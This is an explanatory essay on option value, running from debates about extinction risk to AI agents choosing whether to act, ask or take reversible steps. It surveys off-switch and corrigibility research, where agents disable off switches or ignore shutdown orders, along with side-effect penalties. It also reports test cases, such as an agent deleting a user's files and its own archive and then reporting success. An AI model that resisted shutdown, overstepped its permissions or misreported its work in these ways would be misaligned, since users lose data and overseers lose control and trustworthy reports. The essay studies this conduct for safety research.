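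A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, objects that people in the worst futures are very unlikely to be able or willing to stop. If they could reflect carefully and act together for the common good, their world probably wouldn't have become so bad. The post draws on *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, in which Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) consider whether later generations might decide not to colonise space. They expect most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide worse than people would today. Agents good enough to refrain from colonising space for moral reasons would probably have done it fairly well anyway, so the option adds little in good futures either. The post also draws on Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that if people settle distant stars before they have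 reflected together, the distances may prevent them from coordinating later.

Suppose, for illustration, that the future has a 40% chance of going well, with a value of 100, and a 60% chance of going badly, with a value of −100. Extinction has a value of 0 if we leave out the deaths of everyone now alive, which count heavily against it on almost any moral view. If nobody can ever stop a bad future, survival has an expected value of 40 − 60 = −20. If later generations always recognise a bad future and stop it at once, the expected value is 40. The option to stop therefore adds 60, of which 40 is QOV and 20 is simple option value (SOV).

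Now let q be the chance that people in a bad future would recognise it and stop. Survival is then worth

−20 + 60q.

| Chance that people would stop a bad future (q) | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40 |
| 45% | 7 |
| 33% | 0 |
| 15% | −11 |
| 0% | −20 |

The option matters only in bad futures, so q should be the share of bad futures that contain people who would stop if things were going badly. Suppose that this share is 15%, while 90% of good futures contain such people. Then q is 15%, and survival is worth −11. An analyst who overlooks the objection will use the average over all futures, 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%, and wrongly conclude that survival is worth 7.

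The forum post recommends spending some effort on making the future better if humanity survives. It does not conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. In the example, shifting ten percentage points of probability from the bad future to the good one raises the value of survival from −11 to 7.5. Raising q from 15% to 25% adds only 6, though the example does not show which change would be easier to make.

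Lukas Gloor, whose 2018 essay the post quotes at length, still gives the option some weight. Even a careful society would have some risks of suffering left to reduce, and later generations might discover new considerations. Gloor thinks the argument is highly relevant for people who give a reasonably large probability to moral views on which a good future matters a great deal. For those who give such views only a few percent, he thinks it isn't strong enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

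Someone replying to the post complained that its title would make people think keeping options open is a bad idea in general, when the objection concerns only extinction. The complaint is fair, because a law that expires after 19 years keeps options open without depending on people in a terrible future agreeing to end civilisation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is good on balance, although they think its option value is small.

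Extinction may also be less final than the argument assumes. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, it estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Ending human civilisation might therefore only change who controls the future. In that case, extinction would not have a value of zero, and a later decision to stop would not guarantee an end to the suffering.

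### Whether later generations would act on what they learn

People may learn what is right and do something else. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a dictator who finds out what is valuable and doesn't care. Even if believing something is good automatically made people want it, the dictator could avoid finding out what is valuable.

A more hopeful argument is that future people will be so rich that, once they have everything they want for themselves, they may spend the rest on doing good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) tests this against the behaviour of billionaires, whose combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This suggests that wealth alone won't make people generous, though it is weak evidence about a society far richer than any today.

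Later generations could also act on sincere moral views that people today would find horrifying. A reply to the forum post points out that human societies might punish outsiders severely, or accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits. The option-value argument works best for someone who will make the later choice personally, like the diner in Kreps's model, who is choosing for their own future self. It is weaker when humanity will make the later choice, because humanity is a very different agent from any one of its members.

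Stopping a good future by mistake also does harm. If a good future would be stopped with probability e, survival in the example above is worth −20 + 60q − 40e. Now suppose the chance of a good future is 60% instead of 40%, and later generations choose no better than a coin toss would. Continuing regardless would be worth 60 − 40 = 20, but the coin toss stops half of the good futures and half of the bad ones, which reduces the value to 10. The option to stop is therefore worth −10. QOV can't be negative, but only because its definition assumes that the later choice will be the best one available.

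### Whether a change of values is learning

The planner knows the information has arrived when the ecologists finish their survey, but no similar event marks the end of moral reflection. Ord's standard is a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years. MacAskill similarly hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the right answer if there is one. He would take a failure to converge as evidence that there isn't.

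But people can also converge for reasons unrelated to truth. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Federal pressure is not a moral argument, even if the result is welcome. The apparent moral progress of recent centuries is similarly hard to assess, because people judge it by the values that the process gave them.

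Under Epstein's definition of information, the changes in belief that a finding might cause average out to zero. This gives a partial test of whether a change in values is learning. If people can predict which way their values will move, the change is not simply learning. For example, someone who expects ten years in a ruthless business to make them care less about honesty has no reason to think now that honesty matters less, but does have a reason to commit themselves in advance, like the dieter. Passing the test doesn't prove that a change is learning, because the changes caused by a drug that was equally likely to make someone more or less confident in their moral views would also pass.

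Reflection might also lead to different conclusions each time. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls a person's values "under-defined" if they would confidently reach very different conclusions on different runs of the same process. *Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar point about groups by comparing moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Today's broad agreement on the value of health and wealth may therefore result from how little moral reflection people have done.

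The essay argues that both main views about the nature of morality give grounds for doubt. If moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, people may find them so strange that they refuse to act on them. If there are no such facts, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to converge, even if none of them makes a mistake.

Flexibility can be valuable even if there are no moral facts to discover. Kreps's diner benefits from the longer menu without learning on Friday that steak is objectively better than fish. Leaving options open for a later generation can also be valuable if the earlier one cares about the later one getting what it wants. A parent may leave money to a child without conditions, knowing that the child will probably spend it on things the parent doesn't value. But the parent might attach conditions if they expected the child to use the money to hurt people.

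## When an AI agent should act, ask or choose a step it can undo

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, can often learn what it needs in a minute by asking the user, while the planners at a canyon may wait years for a survey. But *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent's wrong action may change files or accounts irreversibly, whereas people can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. An early mistake in a long task also limits what anyone can correct later.

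### Four choices for one action

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent finds a folder of old files that it could delete permanently. The extra space is worth B = 1. If the user turns out to need the files, the loss is L = 100. Let p be the probability that the user needs them, and let c = 0.1 be the cost of interrupting the user with a question. If the user always answers correctly, the expected values are:

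- B − pL for deleting the files
- (1 − p)B − c for asking first
- 0 for leaving the files alone.

When p is 2%, deleting is worth −1 and asking is worth 0.88, so the agent should ask. Asking is better than deleting whenever p is above c/(L − B), or about 0.1%. An agent that can't ask should delete the files if p is below B/L, or 1%, so being able to ask lowers the highest risk it should accept to about a tenth of that.

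The agent may also be able to move the files to a folder from which the user can restore them for the next 30 days. Like leaving the canyon wild for another year, this gives the user time to discover that the files matter. Let k be the cost of moving the files, r the cost of restoring them, and q the chance that a user who needs them doesn't notice until it is too late. Moving the files is worth

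(1 − p)B − k − p[(1 − q)r + q(L − B)],

which is more than the value of asking if

k + p[(1 − q)r + q(L − B)] < c.

The next table assumes that k is 0.02, r is 1 and q is 1%.

| Chance that the user needs the files | Delete | Move | Ask | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0 | Delete |
| 2% | −1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0 | Move |
| 10% | −9 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0 | Ask |
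| 95% | −94 | −1.85 | −0.05 | 0 | Leave |

With these numbers, the agent should delete the files if p is below about 0.02%, move them if it is between 0.02% and 4%, ask if it is between 4% and 90%, and leave them alone if it is above 90%.

Moving the files is less attractive if the folder is on the same disk, because the user gets no space until the folder is emptied. Moving them also depends on the user noticing in time. When p is 2%, asking becomes better than moving once q is above about 3%. A user who doesn't know that files have been moved is unlikely to notice they are missing, so the agent should report what it has moved. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) suggests that agents often fail to do this. When the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one, some agents went ahead much more often. In one set of tests, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told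 the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, applies a similar standard to vague requests. "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. An agent fails the test if it picks one of these without mentioning the others.

### The off-switch game

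*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general version of the decision to ask. A robot is meant to do what is best for a person but is unsure what the person wants. It is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows the value of U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

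A rational person allows the action only if U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, it can get only the larger of E[U] and 0. Its gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the formula for QOV, with U in place of the advantage of developing the canyon later. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. In the file example, U is 1 if the user doesn't need the files and −99 if they do. When p is 2%, Δ is 0.98, and subtracting the 0.1 lost by asking gives the 0.88 in the table.

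The game addresses the AI safety worry that a robot with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. If the robot is instead unsure of its objective, it can treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that the action would have been bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists who devised the off-switch game. An AI assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and estimates that its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. Alice would approve 60% of the time, and the hotel would then be worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly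 better.

### When the person makes mistakes

A small gain from asking can disappear if people sometimes give the wrong answer. In the second hotel example, Neth supposes that Alice's reply has probability ε of misrepresenting what she wants, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. The file example is less sensitive to wrong answers because the agent has much more to learn. When p is 2%, asking is better than either deleting the files or leaving them alone, as long as the user answers wrongly less than about 30% of the time.

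Good's theorem that free information never hurts still holds in the hotel example. If the assistant could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, it would do at least as well as if it booked immediately. But deferring to Alice means obeying her answer, even when the assistant thinks she has probably made a mistake. The argument for deference therefore depends on the person being reliable as well as the agent being uncertain.

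Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, in which a big red off switch would be a bad idea. They also model an adult who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the person's decisions depend more closely on U. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

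Neth accepts that an assistant that expects Alice to be mistaken is right not to defer, provided its initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers made the assistant uncertain about human preferences because they can't specify them correctly, and choosing the right initial probabilities may be just as hard. Neth also notes that an agent can rationally refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly.

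Sometimes the agent knows things that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a user who wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its deletion code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Computer runs | Payoff with code for 1.0 | Payoff with code for 2.0 |
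|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't describe its code, the user should approve only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the 2.0 code and runs the 1.0 code without asking, because the 1.0 code at worst fails harmlessly. But if the assistant can tell the user which code it has, the user can check that the versions match before approving, and the expected payoff from always asking is 2. A more informative question can therefore remove the reason to act without permission. Garber and colleagues also show that adding only limited communication can make the best policy defer less.

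### When the agent is wrong about its goals

An overconfident agent won't ask when it should. Suppose the true chance that the user needs the files is 2%, but the agent estimates it at 0.05%. The agent deletes them, expecting a value of 0.95, but the true expected value is −1. Asking would have been worth 0.88, so the agent loses 1.88 by not asking. If the true chance is 0.05% and the agent estimates 2%, it asks unnecessarily and loses only 0.05. An agent that can't tell which figure is right should ask if it gives the 2% figure more than about a 2.6% chance of being correct.

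This asymmetry supports the advice in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that designers should err on the side of obedience while an agent's model of people may be wrong. For the long term, the paper argues for agents that can decide when to disobey, because a blindly obedient agent can never do better than the person giving the orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise warn that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

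The error may be in the agent's goals. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines an agent whose reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of those cases, the agent ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, while the person can gain at most 2, so the person would be better off without the agent. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the order, the person can get an expected value of 0.9. But the danger returns if the agent can avoid receiving the order.

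Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raise a related objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that an agent uncertain about human preferences can resist being shut down, gather the remaining evidence and then act on its conclusions. If its method of interpreting the evidence is slightly wrong, it may confidently pursue something that people don't want. In the formula, Δ falls to zero as the agent becomes certain, even if the agent is wrong, which is when people most need the off switch.

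Russell replied that an agent with broad initial beliefs would learn gradually and would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original game. He also argued that designing a method for learning human values is progress, because it is much easier than writing the values down. He compared this to square roots, where writing an algorithm is easier than working out the root of a trillion-digit number by hand. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress, but disagreed about the off switch, because an agent that has learned the wrong values still has a reason to resist being switched off. The dispute is largely about whether designers can give an agent initial beliefs broad enough to include what people really want.

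Another approach is to make deference a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. The agent would then defer even when it is certain its plan is good. The paper bounds the probability of a safety violation when the agent has learned each goal imperfectly, but the bound depends on the size of the learning errors. Strict priority also means that no benefit from the task can justify overriding a person's mistake.

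### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

The off-switch game is about one decision, but agents make many, and most learning algorithms improve by trial and error. Trial and error fails if one mistake ends the attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two untried actions, one leading permanently to high rewards and the other permanently to low ones. An agent with no other information can't tell them apart, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

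An earlier paper gives the agent a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell 2024), the agent faces a series of T situations. In each one, it either acts alone or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance is the product

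μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many groups that the agent never asks about most of them. The agent has to guess in those groups, and although each wrong guess adds only a small risk, the risks accumulate.

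The second result is that, under further assumptions, the agent's regret and the share of situations in which it asks can both fall towards zero. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent must also be able to generalise between similar situations, so that what the mentor did in one is nearly as safe in another that closely resembles it. The algorithm follows the best rule it has learned so far. It asks at random from time to time, and also whenever a situation is too different from those in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action.

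The number of questions can still be very large. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the guaranteed limit on questions grows roughly in proportion to

T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit on how often an agent facing a million situations would ask is about 10% if n is 1 and about 72% if n is 10. With n at 10, the limit would not fall to 10% until T reached 10^42. A real agent might need to ask much less often, but the result shows only that safe learning is possible in principle. It doesn't show that a few questions are enough in practice.

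The later paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards, in settings where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Both papers compare the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor is careless, the agent may learn to be nearly as careless.

### Approvals that nobody reads

People who supervise agents often approve actions without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and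 about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Let h be the share of harmful deletions that the user catches. If the user always approves harmless ones, asking is worth

(1 − p)B − c − p(1 − h)(L − B).

When p is 2%, asking is better than leaving the files alone only if h is above about 56%. When h is 13.6%, asking is worth −0.83. When h is 5%, it is worth −1, the same as deleting the files without asking, because the few mistakes the user catches only offset the interruption. Each unnecessary question therefore does harm beyond the 0.1 lost to the interruption, because it makes the user less likely to read the next one.

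The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But reports from real users support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described giving up on reviewing requests because they were tired, short of time or had too much information to read.

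Anthropic's solution is an automated check that blocks risky actions and lets the rest go ahead. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the check with the testers would have raised the total to just under 90%. In the file example, a check that caught 89% of harmful deletions, cost nothing and never blocked a harmless one would raise the value of going ahead from −1 to 0.76, which is less than the 0.92 from moving the files. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

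Other designs have the agent ask fewer or better questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. This works only if someone has set the sandbox's boundaries correctly. Users can also approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

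A user who approves actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent's later actions may each look acceptable alone, even if together they reveal more than the user intended. The paper recommends organising approval requests around their consequences, so the user can see what the next approval would complete.

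### Delay and repeated risks

Asking takes time as well as attention. Suppose a full disk will stop an online service overnight, a loss of 5, unless the agent frees some space before the user wakes up. When p is 2%, asking and waiting for a reply is now worth 0.88 − 5 = −4.12, and leaving the files alone is worth −5. Deleting them is worth −1, so the agent should delete them if these are its only options. If it can immediately move them to another disk instead, that is much better, with a value of 0.92.

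Freedman and Gleave (2022) similarly argue in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that a household robot would be safe but useless in practice if it asked whether to switch itself off before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate. They also show that an agent may ignore an order to switch off if it has many rounds left to propose something better. Their remedy is to let the person reply "wait", which rejects the proposed action without ending the agent's work. The difference between rejecting an action and ending the work matters for today's agents, which are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission.

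A risk worth taking once may be unacceptable when many agents take it. If the chance p that the user needs the files is 0.05%, an agent that can't move them should delete them without asking. Over 10,000 such deletions, the expected benefit is 10,000 and the expected loss is 500, but the chance that at least one user loses files they needed is over 99%. That is acceptable if the losses fall on separate users who can each bear their own. But copies of the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, and some losses are too large for anyone to bear even once. To keep the chance of any loss in 10,000 deletions below 1%, p must be about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the level at which a single agent should start asking. Agents held to that limit would ask more questions than anyone could answer carefully, so it would be safer to remove their ability to delete files permanently.

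## How AI agents are taught to recognise irreversible actions

In the file example, the agent knew that deleting the folder was permanent and that moving it was not. Agents have to learn this difference, and researchers first worked on the problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. If a designer rewards an agent for carrying a box across a room but forgets to mention the vase in its path, the agent will walk straight through the vase. No designer can list everything an agent shouldn't break, so researchers looked for a general measure of damage to subtract from the reward.

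The simplest measure of irreversibility is whether the agent can still return the world to its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this measure treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad. It also fails when the task itself requires an irreversible step. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and after it breaks the first one, the measure adds no further penalty for anything else it destroys.

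### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed counting how many situations the agent has put out of reach. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the best route. The reachability of y from x is

R(x, y) = E[β^N],

which is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

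d = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0).

Here |S| is the number of possible states. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus λd, where λ sets how much the penalty matters.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. When β is 1, reachability is either 1 or 0. Breaking one vase puts four of the eight states permanently out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, so d is 0.875. Because d rises with each vase broken, an agent that has to break one still has a reason to spare the others.

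The researchers tested the penalty in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, and a slightly longer route pushes it to one side. An agent penalised only for being unable to return to the starting state pushed the box into the corner, because neither route allowed an exact return. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

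The choice of baseline caused more trouble. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents that compared the world with its starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. When the researchers rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only and simulating what would follow in each case, which avoided both problems.

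The exact calculation requires working out how reachable each state is from every other. A folder of 20 files, each either kept or deleted, already has about a million states and a trillion pairs of states. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. If a car on a winding road will crash unless the agent steers, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The good results also depended on tuning λ with a score that reflected what the designer really wanted, and a designer who had forgotten about the vase would not have such a score.

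### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. They expected designers to discover mistakes in the reward and correct them, so they wanted an agent to remain able to pursue the corrected reward, even though nobody knows yet what it will be. Their agent keeps track of how well it could do at a set of other goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the discounted reward it could get on goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's task reward falls by

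λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

Random goals work as stand-ins for the unknown one because the same damage often affects many goals. A broken machine, for example, sets back every plan to make something with it. In the box test, five random goals were enough to keep the box out of the corner.

This reasoning is close to the case for option value, but the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because disabling an off switch increases what an agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. When they counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch, as did an agent using relative reachability. An agent using the full formula passed this test and four others, in which it had to avoid trapping the box, bumping into a person, returning a rescued vase to the belt and blocking a pallet on its way to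 someone.

The agent had to simulate several steps ahead to pass the off-switch test. Suppose one of its other goals gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes this goal worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step leaves it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a change of only 1, although a shutdown would remove all 250. A version that learned by trial and error and could not simulate the future disabled the switch for this reason.

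In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested an agent in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. The agent used only one extra goal, which a neural network generated from the agent's random exploration.

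| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of an ordinary agent's | Reward compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

The method works outside tiny gridworlds, though unevenly. On the removal task, a much cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects but resulted in a lower reward. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving altogether. The penalty also shapes only the behaviour the agent ends up learning, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

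### Rewards for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. They gave the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out other tasks. Apart from a factor for whether the current task has ended, the bonus is

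λ Σ_i F(i) E[β^(N_i)],

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and N_i is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it.

The bonus has the same form as Kreps's formula for the value of a menu. The world the agent leaves behind is the menu, and the possible tasks are the diner's possible tastes. Since the agent will know the task before acting, the bonus corresponds to E[max(P, D)], the value of a wild canyon to a planner who will learn. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to option value.

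Rewarding the agent directly for keeping options open brought back the problem in the sushi restaurant. The agent took the customer's dish because a future task might need it. The researchers fixed this by imagining a second agent that has done nothing so far and replacing N_i with the longer of the two agents' completion times. The real agent then gains nothing by saving a dish that the customer would otherwise have eaten.

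The next table gives the average number of unwanted acts per attempt. The coin puzzles are versions of Sokoban, a game where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-coin puzzle | Three-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
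| Future tasks, no comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle. The neural network could handle it but still trapped about one box per attempt.

Krakovna and colleagues also changed their minds about the baseline. Suppose an agent leaves a house to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the step-by-step comparison they had recommended in 2018, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door and has no reason to close it afterwards. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted gives it a reason to close the door, but the same comparison led an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both undo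 the agent's own effects. People want only the first, and a formula with no information about their wishes can't distinguish the two.

An invented example shows which methods measure options and which only measure change. Suppose an agent could achieve 0.5 on each of three equally likely goals if it did nothing. Repairing a machine would raise two of them to 0.8. Breaking it would lower one to 0 and another to 0.4. If λ is 1 and each method averages over the three goals, the agent's reward changes as follows.

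| Method | Repair the machine | Break the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0 | −0.2 |
| Attainable utility preservation | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Future tasks, no comparison | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | −0.2 |

Attainable utility preservation penalises change, so it discourages repairing damage as much as causing it. The other methods respond to lost options, but they only roughly approximate option value because they usually give every state or task the same weight. An agent would then be penalised far more for deleting a thousand temporary files than for deleting one thesis. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the weights from people, which would require some of the work that the methods were supposed to save.

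### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues, describes a way to detect irreversible actions without a list of goals or states. People can tell when a film of a glass falling off a table is running backwards, but a film of a door swinging shut looks normal in either direction. The researchers trained a neural network to predict which of two moments in a recording of an agent's behaviour came first. The recordings already contain the order, so nobody has to label the data. If the network predicts the order with near certainty, the agent probably can't go back from the later moment to the earlier one. If it does no better than chance, the agent has probably seen the same change happen in both directions.

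An agent can use the network's estimate to avoid irreversible moves while it explores, or refuse any move whose estimated irreversibility is above a threshold. The researchers tested this on balancing a pole on a moving cart, crossing a lawn that footsteps would spoil, and playing Sokoban. In the simpler tests, the agents learned to avoid failure and side effects completely, even without seeing the task reward.

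The network can judge a reversible action to be irreversible if the agent never reverses it. For example, if an agent switches a light on but never off, darkness always comes before light in the data, so the network may treat switching the light on as irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that a single threshold rarely suits every situation, and that comparing only moments close together in time misses changes that take longer to reverse. Its method instead keeps a running estimate of whether the agent can return to an earlier state within a chosen number of steps, and rolls the agent back after some bad moves. Rolling back is easy in a simulator but not possible for a physical robot that has dropped a glass.

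Even a perfect detector of irreversible actions would flag both breaking a vase and breaking an egg without measuring what either is worth, so the agent would still have to decide whether to act. Researchers also find it hard to tell whether an agent does badly because mistakes are permanent or because the task is difficult. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a set of tests designed to separate these two causes.

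### What language-model agents do

Agents built on language models have an advantage over those in the gridworlds because their training data includes many manuals and forum posts about which commands delete files permanently. They don't need to break anything to find out. But no one can list all the states of a company's computer system, so the formulas above don't apply to it directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the Q-values with any method of scoring actions. Its method adjusts λ as the agent works, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This guarantee suits mistakes that are tolerable individually, but it is less useful when a single mistake, such as permanently deleting a company's database, would be disastrous.

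Tests suggest that agents often don't use what they know. In one case from *AgentAbstain*, the instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder, which should have made the agent suspect a mistake. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking, also deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another case, an agent tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. A test that checked only the final balance would have counted this as safe.

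The results also depend on which actions count as destructive. *AgentS4D* (2026), which tests agents that work with people's files, includes encrypting, corrupting and overwriting data as well as deleting it. A safeguard that checks only for delete commands would miss the other three.

An agent can also quit the task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents are safer when they can quit selectively. The evidence comes from 144 simulated cases involving tools such as Gmail, Dropbox, a bank account and a command line, where the risks included losing data and money. Like leaving the files alone in the earlier example, quitting keeps the user's options open but leaves the work undone.

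### A deleted database

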